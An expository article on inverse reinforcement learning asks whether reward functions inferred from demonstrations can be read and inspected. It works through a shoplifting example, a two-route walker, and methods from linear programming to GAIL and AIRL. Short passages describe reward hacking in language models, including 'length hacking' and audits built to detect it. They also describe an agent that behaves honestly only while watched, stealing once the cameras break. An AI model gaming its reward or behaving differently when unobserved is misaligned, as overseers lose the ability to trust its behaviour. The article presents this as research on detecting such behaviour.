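# Can Reward Functions Learned from Expert Demonstrations Be Read and Inspected?

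## Learning a reward from an expert, and why one would read it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring the goal an expert's behaviour seems to serve. A program takes recordings of the expert at work, such as a driver, and infers a reward function. This function gives a number to each state, action or change of state, high for what the expert seems to seek and low for what they seem to avoid. An artificial agent can then train on that function to find behaviour that collects high numbers. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They wanted to use IRL to pass on skills and to find out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

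A person can also look at an inferred reward. This matters when people want an agent to follow a rule, such as paying before leaving a shop, but have only examples of behaviour to teach it with. They might read the reward to check whether the agent has learned the rule. It is not obvious that anyone can do this, though, and the difficulties appear even in a very small example.

### A shop as a decision problem

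Researchers usually model such tasks as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward function. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

*Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) describes an MDP about shoplifting. An agent with 50 dollars is in a shop with a trinket on the shelf. The agent can pick the trinket up, put it down, buy it or leave. The state records whether the trinket is on the shelf, whether the agent is holding it, whether the agent has paid, and whether the agent is still inside. An agent that leaves with an unpaid trinket is caught with a small probability $p$. On leaving, the agent receives these rewards: 60 for having the trinket, −30 if it bought the trinket,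 and −100 if it is caught stealing. Each time step inside the shop gives a reward of −0.1.

A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, possibly at random with given probabilities. An agent that follows a policy collects a series of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \ldots$, and their discounted return is

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts for 7.29. Discounting gives early rewards more weight, and a factor below 1 keeps the total finite when a task never ends. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

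In the shop, the best policy depends on $p$. If we ignore the small time penalty and the discount, buying nets 60 − 30 = 30 and stealing nets 60 − 100$p$ on average, so stealing is better whenever $p$ is below 0.3. This assumes that a caught thief keeps the trinket, which Arnold and colleagues do not specify. If the shop takes it back, stealing nets 60 − 160$p$ and the threshold drops to 0.1875. If the trinket's price is above 60, buying is worse than leaving empty-handed, and stealing is better than leaving whenever $p$ is below 0.6, if a caught thief keeps the trinket.

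### Copying the expert, inferring the reward, matching the performance

Suppose $p$ is 0.1. An expert who maximises this reward steals the trinket, for an expected reward of 50. A recording shows the expert picking up the trinket and leaving. Such a recorded sequence of states and actions is called a demonstration. A learner can use it in three ways.

Behavioural cloning trains a model to copy an expert's actions, without using a reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps as collecting demonstrations, choosing a model that maps states to actions, choosing a measure of the gap between the model's action and the expert's, and adjusting the model until the gap is small. The method's known weakness is drift, in which a small error takes the learner slightly off the expert's path, where it has fewer examples to go by and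 makes a larger error that takes it further off. For example, recordings of a driver who never leaves the lane don't show how to get back into it. An algorithm named DAgger lets the learner drive, asks the expert what the right action would have been in each state the learner reached, and retrains on the enlarged data. Another method has the learner estimate its own confidence and call for the expert when that is low. Both reduce drift, but the learner still depends on having good actions to copy.

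IRL looks for the reward behind the actions. It seeks a function $R$ under which the expert's policy $\pi_E$ does at least as well as any alternative $\pi$:

$$V_R^{\pi_E}(s) \ge V_R^{\pi}(s) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every policy } \pi,$$

where $V_R^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected discounted return from state $s$. Gammelli and colleagues compare the two approaches on a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A clone learns to turn right at a certain junction, and is lost at a junction the expert never passed. A learner that infers a preference for roads with high speed limits and few stop signs can choose a route through streets it has no recording of.

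Apprenticeship learning, in the narrower sense, aims only to perform as well as the expert. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pieter Abbeel and Ng (2004) assume that the expert maximises a weighted sum of known features, which are measured properties such as speed or distance to the next car. They use IRL as a step towards a good policy, and the reward they infer need not be the expert's. Gammelli and colleagues show that a learner whose discounted feature totals match the expert's will score about as well as the expert even if it has the weights wrong. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that the inferred reward is the right one.

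All three learners end up stealing when given the thief's demonstrations. IRL is working as designed when it does this, because its aim is to recover the expert's reward. It may recover that reward exactly and still fail the people who wanted an honest customer.

### Readable, inspectable, and right by what standard

A norm is a rule about what an agent must, may or must not do, and it can depend on what happened earlier. For example, an agent may walk out of the shop with the trinket only if it has paid. The intended norm is the one that the people training the agent want it to follow. The demonstrations may not follow this norm, and in the shop example they don't.

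A reward function can be readable or inspectable without being right. It is readable if a person can work out from its written form what reward a described situation gets. It is inspectable if a person can find out what it rewards, either by reading it or by probing it, for instance by feeding in invented situations and noting the rewards it returns.

A reward can be easy to read and still be wrong. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) give the example of a car that learns from human drivers. An indicator on the dashboard lights up whenever a driver brakes, and the learner comes to reward braking while the indicator is on. This rule is easy to understand and fits the recordings, because the light is on in them exactly when the driver is braking. But the light isn't why people brake, and a reader quickly notices that the rule leaves out pedestrians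 and cars ahead.

For a reward that is right but unreadable, take a maze where the intended goal is to reach the exit, with a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 for everything else. Let $\Phi$ be any function that gives each state a number, with 0 at the exit, and replace the reward $R$ by

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s$ is the state before the action $a$ and $s'$ the state after it. This change is potential shaping. Along any run the added terms cancel: what the agent gains from $\Phi$ on entering a state it pays back, one discount step later, on leaving. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ survives, a constant set by the starting state, so the best policies stay exactly as they were. Now let a large neural network compute $\Phi$ from a camera image. The new reward is as right as the old one, and nobody can tell from the network's weights what a given step through the maze earns.

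Such a reward may still be inspectable. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) describes a method that uses shaping to look for a simpler equivalent reward, such as one that is zero almost everywhere. In the paper's small test problems, the method recovers simple rewards from heavily shaped ones.

### Why not just watch the policy?

The oldest argument for reading the reward instead of studying the agent's behaviour directly is that a goal takes less to describe than the means of achieving it. Ng and Russell called the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Michaud and colleagues borrow an illustration from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky: when a friend drives him to the airport through a city he does not know, he cannot predict a single turn, but he can predict where the drive will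 end. Michaud and colleagues expect this gap in complexity to widen, because more capable agents will have more intricate policies, while the complexity of human objectives stays constant or grows slowly.

The illustration makes the argument look slightly stronger than it is, because Yudkowsky already knows the goal in English before he gets into the car. An IRL algorithm outputs weights or a network, and a goal that is short in principle can take up a lot of space in that form. Michaud and colleagues themselves expect human objectives to be too complicated to write by hand. So the argument supports the claim that the reward is probably easier to understand than the policy, but it doesn't show whether the reward is easy enough to understand.

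The shop example suggests a better reason to read a reward, which is that it can help predict what an agent will do in circumstances where nobody has yet watched it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless while the reward still applies. Suppose the shop installs cameras, so that $p$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Stealing now nets 10 and buying nets 30, so an agent that plans from the payoffs switches to buying, while a clone of the thief carries on stealing. The reverse case is more worrying. An agent that learned in the guarded shop buys its trinket every time and looks honest. Its payoffs, if one could read them, would show that it will steal as soon as the cameras break and $p$ falls below 0.3, which watching it in the guarded shop could never reveal. However, the reader needs the payoffs the agent actually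 works from, and *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cautions that several rewards can explain the same optimal policy, so it is unclear whether an inferred reward will carry over to an environment with different transition probabilities.

Reading the reward also helps diagnose failures. Michaud and colleagues observe that the common way to evaluate a learned reward is to train a policy on it and see how well the policy does. If the policy does badly, the reward may be wrong, or the reward may be fine and training may have failed to find a good policy for it. Inspecting the reward can distinguish these two problems, which need different fixes, and can be done before anyone trains or releases a policy.

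Recent work applies these reasons to language models. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes rewards built from measured properties of a text, where demonstrations determine how the properties combine for each audience. In a study of "length hacking", inspecting those rewards revealed a feature that the model could exploit, and refitting the reward during training suppressed the observed exploitation. *IR$^3$* (2026) uses IRL to reconstruct the objective that training on human feedback left in a language model, so that an auditor can look for signs of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what people wanted. The two projects need different things from IRL, because a reward that an agent is about to train on is its training goal by construction, regardless of whose goal it was before, while a reward reconstructed from a finished model is only a hypothesis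 about that model. An auditor can read the reconstructed reward correctly and still be wrong about what the model pursues.

### The argument for inspection

Put together, the case for reading learned rewards is an argument with four premises:

1. Demonstrations determine the reward closely enough.
2. Somebody can write that reward in a readable form that still expresses the norm.
3. A person who inspects it can tell what behaviour it will produce.
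4. Inspection reveals the errors that matter.

If all four premises hold, people can inspect a reward to find out whether an agent has learned the norm they meant. Catching a mistake requires less. Any driver who reads the rule about the brake light can see that it is wrong, no matter how many other rewards would have fit the same recordings. But a judgment that a reward is sound is unreliable if any one of the premises fails.

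The shop example raises a problem for each of them. In the guarded version, with $p = 0.5$, the original payoffs explain why an expert would always buy, since stealing would net only 10. A different reward that subtracts 100 for every theft, caught or not, also explains it, since stealing would then net −40. The first reward describes a customer who fears the cameras and the second describes one who objects to theft, but the recordings from this shop would be the same for both.

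Whether a reward can express "pay before you leave" depends on what the state contains. Here the state records whether the agent has paid. Without that entry, a customer and an uncaught thief would be in the same state once they were outside with a trinket, so any reward function defined on those states would give them the same reward. Arnold and colleagues make a wider objection to IRL, based on norms that depend on the past.

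Predicting behaviour from a reward is harder than reading its numbers. The shop's payoffs look like ordinary commerce, with a benefit for having the goods, a cost for buying them and a penalty for getting caught. Whether they lead to theft depends on $p$, which is part of the transition probabilities, not the reward. Shaping can also mislead a reader who sees every number. Consider a corridor with two squares, A and B, and an exit beyond B, with a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and $\gamma = 0.9$. Shape it with $\Phi(A) = 5$, $\Phi(B) = -2$ and 0 at the exit. Stepping from A to B now earns −6.8, stepping back from B to A earns 6.5, and stepping from B to the exit earns 3. An agent that plans well will leave from B, because leaving is worth 3 and shuttling between B and A for ever has a total discounted value of 2. A reader who sees 6.5 next to 3 will expect it to turn back.

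The shop's payoffs are faulty because they include no penalty for theft itself, an omission that is easy to miss unless the reader already has the norm in mind and looks for it. Michaud and colleagues give a similar warning about their own inspection methods, which can reveal problems in a learned reward but are not guaranteed to, and which could leave engineers with "a false sense of security".

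## How a policy or a reward is recovered from demonstrations

How much a reader can learn from an inferred reward depends on the algorithm that produced it. Many rewards usually fit the same demonstrations, and algorithms differ in how they select one or avoid having to select.

To compare the methods by hand, take a walker who goes home by one of two routes. Route A has length 2 and one muddy stretch, and route B has length 4 and no mud. In ten recorded walks, the walker takes B eight times and A twice. Suppose the reward for a route is $w_L \times \text{length} + w_M \times \text{mud}$, with no discounting. Most people would guess that the walker dislikes mud and puts up with the extra distance.

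### Rewards that make the expert optimal

Ng and Russell assumed that the expert behaves optimally and worked out which rewards would make that true. With $n$ states, the reward is a list $R$ of $n$ numbers. Write $a^*$ for the expert's action in each state, whatever it is, and $P_{a^*}$ for the matrix whose row $i$ gives the chances of moving from state $i$ to each state when the expert acts. The values of the states under the expert's policy satisfy $V = R + \gamma P_{a^*}V$, so $V = (I - \gamma P_{a^*})^{-1}R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The expert's action is optimal if no other action leads to more valuable states on average:

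$$(P_{a^*} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a^*})^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a,$$

where the inequality holds separately in each state. The transition probabilities and the discount factor are known, so these are linear inequalities in $R$. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that $R = 0$ always satisfies them. An agent that earns nothing anywhere can't do better by changing its behaviour.

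Ng and Russell therefore added an objective to choose among the solutions:

$$\max_R \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{a \ne a^*} \big(P_{a^*}(i) - P_a(i)\big)(I - \gamma P_{a^*})^{-1}R \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} |R_i| ,$$

subject to the inequalities above and to a limit $R_{\max}$ on the size of each $R_i$. Here $P_a(i)$ is row $i$ of the matrix. The first sum is a margin: in each state, it measures how much worse the best alternative to the expert's action would be. The second sum penalises large rewards and pushes most of them to zero. A standard linear-programming solver can find the answer.

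Suppose the walker always takes B, and each route is a single state. The rewards of the other states cancel out of the comparison, so the solver maximises $(R_B - R_A) - \lambda(|R_A| + |R_B|)$. If $R_{\max}$ is 10 and $\lambda$ is below 1, the solver returns 10 for B, −10 for A and 0 everywhere else. If $\lambda$ is above 1, it returns 0 everywhere. The first table is very easy to read, but the researcher chose the 10, and the preference for B over A was already clear from the recordings.

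In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) prove that a critical value of $\lambda$ exists in general, above which the zero reward is the best solution. They suggest searching for a value just below it to get the simplest nonzero reward. They also confirm that $R_{\max}$ affects only the sizes of the rewards, not which states have one.

The method can do better with many states than it does on the walk, because each state where the expert acts adds a constraint. Zhu and colleagues tried it on a 16-by-16 grid where 10% of moves went in a random direction. Given the complete optimal policy, the solver took 1.65 seconds to find a reward with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the reward that had produced the policy. (A score of 1 would mean the two were proportional, and a random reward would score about 0.) The best policy under the recovered reward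 chose the expert's action in 94% of squares. The rest are probably ties, since the inequalities allow another action to be just as good as the expert's. A person can view such a reward as a map of the grid with most squares blank.

The walker who takes B eight times in ten is harder for this method. A policy that mixes two routes is optimal only if both are worth the same, so the method has to treat the walker as indifferent between them. Zhu and colleagues describe a similar problem with experts who pursue several goals in turn, for whom the solver is likely to return a reward of zero. They cut the recording into stretches and infer a separate reward for each, which they demonstrate on a simulated snake that chases one target after another. They gave the program the times when the target moved. Without those times, somebody has to decide where one goal ends and the next begins before any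 reward can be inferred.

*Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Vroman, 2014) describes how Ng and Russell also handled larger problems. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features. When they had only recorded trajectories, they started with a random policy and repeatedly looked for weights under which the expert did better than the policies found so far.

### Matching the expert's feature totals

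Abbeel and Ng built on this loop but changed its aim. They define the feature expectations of a policy $\pi$ as

$$\mu(\pi) = E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big],$$

where $\phi(s_t)$ is the list of feature values in the state at time $t$. If the reward is $w \cdot \phi(s)$, then the value of the policy is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. The learner estimates the expert's feature expectations $\mu_E$ by averaging over the recordings, and then looks for a policy that matches them:

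1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most a small number $\epsilon$.
4. Otherwise, train a new policy on the reward with those weights, compute its feature expectations and return to step 2.

At the end, the learner can mix the policies it has found by picking one at random, with suitable probabilities, at the start of each run. The mixture $\tilde\pi$ has feature expectations within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, and so for any weights $w$ of length at most 1,

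$$|w \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \;\le\; \|w\|\,\|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E\| \;\le\; \epsilon .$$

This bound covers all such weights at once, which is why good performance is such weak evidence about the expert's own.

The walk example shows that the weights can badly mislead, because two runs of the loop can reach the same behaviour from opposite rewards. The walker's average feature totals are 3.6 for length and 0.2 for mud. Suppose the loop begins with a policy that always takes A, with totals (2, 1). The widest margin comes from weights that point from (2, 1) towards (3.6, 0.2), which are (0.894, −0.447). These weights fit somebody who likes long walks and dislikes mud. The best policy for them is to always take B, and a mixture of 80% B and 20% A then matches the walker exactly. Now suppose the loop begins with a policy that always takes B, with totals (4, 0). The weights are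 (−0.894, 0.447), which fit somebody who dislikes long walks and likes mud. The best policy for them is to always take A, and the loop ends with the same mixture. On the next pass of either run, no weights separate the walker from the mixture, so the final reward is either zero or a reward under which the two routes tie.

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* suggests that these weights are better thought of as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the policies found so far. The weights depend on those policies as well as on the expert.

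Even so, the weights can look sensible. Abbeel and Ng demonstrated five driving styles in a simulator, for two minutes each, and published some of the weights behind the policies that imitated them:

| Demonstrated style | Collision | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | −0.077 | 0.008 | 0.032 | −0.004 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.234 | 0.049 | 0.058 | −0.006 |
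| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | −0.106 | −0.039 | 0.093 | 0.008 |
| Off-road on the right, returning to hit cars | 0.108 | −0.067 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.009 | 0.813 | −0.510 | −0.015 |

The sign of the collision weight separates the careful drivers from the aggressive ones, and the weight is close to zero for the driver who ignores other cars. Anyone who wanted a safe driver would reject the second and fourth rows. Small differences between weights are less reliable. The driver in the fourth row spent about 71% of the time off the road and 29% in the right lane, yet the right lane has a slightly higher weight than off-road. The other features may explain this, since Abbeel and Ng printed weights for only six of the fifteen. They also ran the loop for 30 rounds for each style and chose one of the resulting policies by inspection, so the table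 shows whatever weights happened to go with that policy. They write that the values "generally make intuitive sense" and that their theory guarantees nothing about them.

The performance guarantee depends on having the right features. Abbeel and Ng show that if the expert's reward is only approximately a weighted sum of the features, the learner's possible shortfall grows in proportion to the largest approximation error. In the shop, that error could be very large if the features left out payment.

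### Maximum entropy

Matching feature totals leaves a choice between policies as well as between rewards, because many different mixtures of behaviour can have the same totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing the distribution over trajectories that matches the expert's totals and is otherwise as random as possible. Entropy is the measure of randomness. When actions have certain outcomes, this gives a trajectory $\zeta$ with feature totals $f_\zeta$ the probability

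$$P(\zeta) = \frac{\exp(w \cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(w)},$$

where $Z(w)$ is the sum of $\exp(w \cdot f)$ over all trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and better ones are exponentially more likely. An expert who sometimes takes the worse route no longer breaks the model, which treats that as ordinary randomness.

To fit the weights, the learner maximises the probability of the recorded trajectories. The gradient of the average log-probability is

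$$\nabla L(w) = \bar f_E - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\, f_\zeta ,$$

the expert's average feature totals minus the totals the model expects. If the expert has less mud than the model expects, the weight on mud goes down. The fitting stops when the two sets of totals agree, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about performance applies here too.

For the walk, the model has to make B four times as likely as A. The ratio of the two probabilities is $\exp(2w_L - w_M)$, because B is longer by 2 and has one muddy stretch fewer. The fit is therefore exact whenever

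$$2w_L - w_M = \ln 4 \approx 1.386 .$$

The weights (0, −1.386) satisfy this equation and describe someone who dislikes mud and doesn't care about distance. The weights (0.693, 0) also satisfy it, but describe someone who likes long walks and doesn't care about mud. A third solution, (−1, −3.386), is perhaps the most believable, and describes someone who dislikes both but minds mud more. Maximum entropy gives a single distribution over routes, 80% for B and 20% for A, but every point on a line of weights produces that distribution.

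The weights a person reads then depend on details of the fitting. Starting from weights of zero, the model's expected totals are 3 and 0.5, so the gradient is (0.6, −0.3). Every later step points the same way, and the fitting ends at about (0.555, −0.277), which describes a walker who likes distance and mildly dislikes mud. Starting from (−1, −2) instead, it ends at about (−0.445, −2.277), which describes a walker who dislikes both. A penalty on the total size of the weights doesn't fix this, because the result then depends on the units. The smallest weights that fit exactly are (0.693, 0), which describe a walker who likes distance and is indifferent to mud. If length is recorded in units ten times as large, so that the routes measure 0.2 and 0.4, the smallest weights become (0, −1.386), which describe a walker who dislikes mud and is indifferent to distance.

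The size of the weights is also ambiguous. If the walker had taken B 99 times in 100, the right-hand side of the equation would be $\ln 99$, or about 4.6. That could mean a stronger dislike of mud, or the same dislike in a walker who makes fewer careless choices.

With richer data, the method can produce costs that a taxi driver could understand and dispute. Ziebart and colleagues used it on GPS recordings from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their road network had over 300,000 segments, described by 22 features for road type, speed, number of lanes and the turns between segments. When the model was given the start and end of a new trip, its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a model that chose the fastest route. They then converted the learned costs to seconds by setting the cost of interstate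 driving to the time it takes at 65 miles per hour. Each kind of turn has its own cost, and every new segment adds 1.4 seconds, which discourages routes made of many short roads.

The formula needs an approximation when actions have uncertain outcomes. Ziebart and colleagues multiply the probability of each trajectory by the probabilities of its transitions, and assume that this randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. That assumption is reasonable for roads, but much less so for a thief whose choices depend on the chance of getting caught. Vroman describes a later version, maximum causal entropy, for settings where the agent learns outcomes only as it goes along.

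### A distribution over rewards

Bayesian IRL doesn't choose a single reward at all. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a prior $P(R)$, which states how plausible each reward is before anyone sees the expert, and update it with the demonstrations $D$:

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\,P(R), \qquad P(a \mid s, R) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\, Q^*_R(s,a)\big).$$

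Here $Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\alpha$ represents how reliably the expert picks the better action. Multiplying the probabilities of all the recorded actions gives $P(D \mid R)$.

The walker might have one of three candidate rewards, with $\alpha = 1$. Somebody who dislikes mud has the reward (0, −1.386), with a prior probability of 45%, somebody who likes long walks has (0.693, 0), at 5%, and somebody who is indifferent has (0, 0), at 50%. The first two rewards each give the ten recorded walks a probability of $0.8^8 \times 0.2^2 \approx 0.0067$, while indifference gives them $0.5^{10} \approx 0.00098$. After the update, the dislike of mud has a probability of about 79%, the liking for long walks about 9% and indifference about 13%. The walks are good evidence against indifference, but they leave the odds between the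 dislike of mud and the liking for long walks at the prior value of nine to one. No number of further walks on these two routes would change those odds.

Because the prior is explicit, a reader who disagrees with the nine-to-one odds here can see where they came from and change them. In maximum-entropy fitting, the starting weights and the units determined the answer to the same question without anyone having to state an assumption.

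A distribution over rewards is harder to look at than one reward, so researchers often reduce it to its average. Vroman explains that the average is the best single estimate for minimising the squared distance from the true reward, and that the best policy for the average reward is also the best compromise across the distribution. For the walker, the average is about (0.06, −1.09). Someone who saw only those two numbers would conclude that distance hardly matters to the walker, and would miss the 9% chance, under the distribution, that distance is all the walker cares about.

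The likelihood formula also affects the reward a reader will find. Ziebart and colleagues describe a map with three equally good paths, two of which share their first step. A model that compares whole paths gives each one a probability of a third. A model that compares actions one at a time, like the Bayesian one above, gives half to the path that branches off alone and a quarter to each of the others. If a driver uses all three paths equally often, the path model assigns them equal rewards, while the action model must assign each of the two that share a step a reward $\ln 2$ higher than the third, though nothing the driver did suggests that preference.

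The computation required has limited the use of Bayesian IRL. PolicyWalk, Ramachandran and Amir's sampling algorithm, draws many candidate rewards and has to work out how an optimal agent would behave under each one. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces ValueWalk, which samples the action values $Q$ instead and then computes the reward they imply by subtracting the discounted value of the next state. This step takes much less computation than planning.

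### Learning by telling the learner from the expert

Methods from the past decade use neural networks where the older ones used lists of weights. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced one of the most influential in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), known as GAIL. It trains two networks against each other. The discriminator $D(s,a)$ estimates the probability that a state and action came from the learner and not the expert, and the learner's policy $\pi$ tries to make that impossible to tell:

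$$\min_\pi \max_D \; E_{\pi}[\log D(s,a)] + E_{\pi_E}[\log(1 - D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi).$$

The last term encourages randomness in the policy, where $H(\pi)$ is its entropy. The learner trains on the reward $-\log D(s,a)$, which is high where its behaviour looks like the expert's. This is close to Abbeel and Ng's loop, but it uses a neural network as the classifier and doesn't need a hand-made list of features.

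The discriminator left at the end of training can't be read as the expert's reward, as the walk shows. Without the entropy term, if the learner currently takes each route half the time, the best discriminator gives B a value of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.8), or 0.385, and A a value of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or 0.714. The rewards are then 0.955 for B and 0.336 for A, so the learner takes B more often. If it overshoots and takes B nine times in ten, the rewards become 0.636 for B and 1.099 for A, which now favors A. Once the learner matches the walker, the discriminator's value is 0.5 for both routes and the reward is 0.693 for both. Training has succeeded, but this reward would fit someone with no preference between the routes. Real training rarely reaches this balance, so a finished discriminator will probably have some structure, but that structure reflects the learner's remaining mistakes as well as the expert's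 aims.

Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine changed the discriminator to prevent this, in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their method, AIRL, uses

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s') + \pi(a \mid s)},$$

where $D$ is now the probability that the transition came from the expert. The learner's current policy appears in the formula, so the network $f$ doesn't have to go flat when the learner catches up. At the balance point $D$ is one half, which means that $\exp f$ equals the probability of the expert's action. For the walk, $f$ is $\ln 0.8$ for B and $\ln 0.2$ for A, and the difference between them is 1.386, the same number that maximum entropy gave.

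At this point $f$ is still only the logarithm of the expert's policy, and a reader would learn no more from it than from the policy. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into two networks:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The terms with $h$ have the form of potential shaping, so they can absorb the part of $f$ that only reflects how promising the next state is, and leave $g$ as the reward. Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ equals the expert's reward up to a constant if that reward depends only on the state, actions have deterministic outcomes and the states are suitably connected. To test whether $g$ was still useful after the environment changed, they learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot, disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The robot learned a different way to move. A version of the reward that also took the action as input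 did not transfer.

This is easier to inspect than GAIL, because $g$ is meant to approximate the expert's reward and a person can query it state by state. But because $g$ depends only on the state, it cannot represent a norm about how to do something, such as putting a parcel down instead of throwing it, unless the state records how the parcel got there. The ambiguity between mud and distance also remains. In the walk, $g$ would be 1.386 higher on route B than on route A, and a network that takes both length and mud as inputs could produce that difference from either one.

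### What people use now

Researchers still use all of these approaches, though for different purposes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey IRL alongside the work of economists who infer people's preferences from their choices. Among IRL methods, they describe maximum-entropy methods, adversarial methods and model-free methods, which learn values from successive steps in the data without needing the transition probabilities. Ng and Russell's linear program is used for smaller problems. Zhu and colleagues recommend it for psychology and neuroscience, where researchers infer what an animal or a person was seeking and need the same answer each time they run the analysis.

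Methods descended from GAIL are popular, but not everyone counts them as IRL. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) groups them with behavioural cloning as ways of copying what an expert does, and reserves IRL for methods that try to infer why the expert does it. Only five of the 31 works it reviews in detail are in the IRL category. Much of the recent work on learning from experts therefore doesn't try to produce a reward that anyone could read.

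The economists have a stronger reason to get the reward right. Rawat and Rust cite a model of car ownership in Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Researchers inferred people's preferences from their behaviour under that tax, then used those preferences to predict the effects of a lower one.

Economists and IRL researchers have arrived at the same formula, in which the probability of a choice grows exponentially with the value of the action, but they interpret the randomness differently. IRL researchers often treat an occasional worse choice as a mistake, while economists usually assume that the person knew something the observer didn't. The walker may have taken the muddy route on those two days by mistake, or because they were late for dinner. The fitted weights are the same in both cases, but a reader would need to know which it was to tell whether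 the walker has a rule against mud.

The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Recommendations based on the reward improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%. Like the Pittsburgh taxi model, it ranks roads by what drivers seem to prefer. A person could read through the taxi model's 22 weights in a few minutes, but could check the Google reward only by choosing particular routes and seeing how it scores them.

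## How far demonstrations determine the reward

A reward is identifiable if demonstrations determine it, up to differences specified in advance. Some differences are harmless. For example, if an agent will only work where the expert worked, any reward with the same best policies as the expert's reward will do. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) group all possible rewards that would produce the same data, then ask whether every reward in a group would serve the intended use equally well. They assume unlimited data, so more demonstrations could not distinguish between rewards in the same group.

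### Changes that no recording reveals

If the observer assumes only that the expert always acts optimally, the all-zero reward that satisfied Ng and Russell's inequalities fits any behaviour, and so does any other constant reward. Multiplying a reward by a positive number also doesn't change which policies are best, so the observer can't tell from the demonstrations how strongly the expert cares overall.

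Potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move, is harder to spot. Over a run through states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_n$, the added terms come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The terms for the states in between cancel, because each $\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the run never ends, $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ approaches zero, and if it does end, $\Phi$ must be zero at the final state. In either case, only the constant $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains.

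Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced this change in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* as a way to give a learning agent hints. They traced some well-known bugs in such hints to bonuses that didn't have this form. They also showed that, apart from positive scaling, any other change may alter which policy is best unless one assumes more about the environment.

Shaping can make a reward look as if it contains a norm. For example, a shopper might object to shoplifting only because of the fine. If $\Phi$ is 100 while the shopper is holding an unpaid trinket and 0 otherwise, and there is no discounting, picking up the trinket now earns 100. Leaving without paying earns −40 instead of 60 if nobody notices, and −140 instead of −40 if the shop catches the thief. Both entries for theft are now penalties, as they should be in an honest customer's reward. But paying for the trinket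 also earns 100 less, so an agent with this reward still steals whenever the chance of getting caught is below 0.3.

Within a single known environment, even more changes to the reward leave the demonstrations unchanged. When an action has several possible outcomes, reward can move from one outcome to another as long as the action's average reward stays the same. Skalse and colleagues call this $S'$-redistribution, after the symbol for the next state. $S'$-redistribution also allows any reward for an impossible transition, because that transition never happens.

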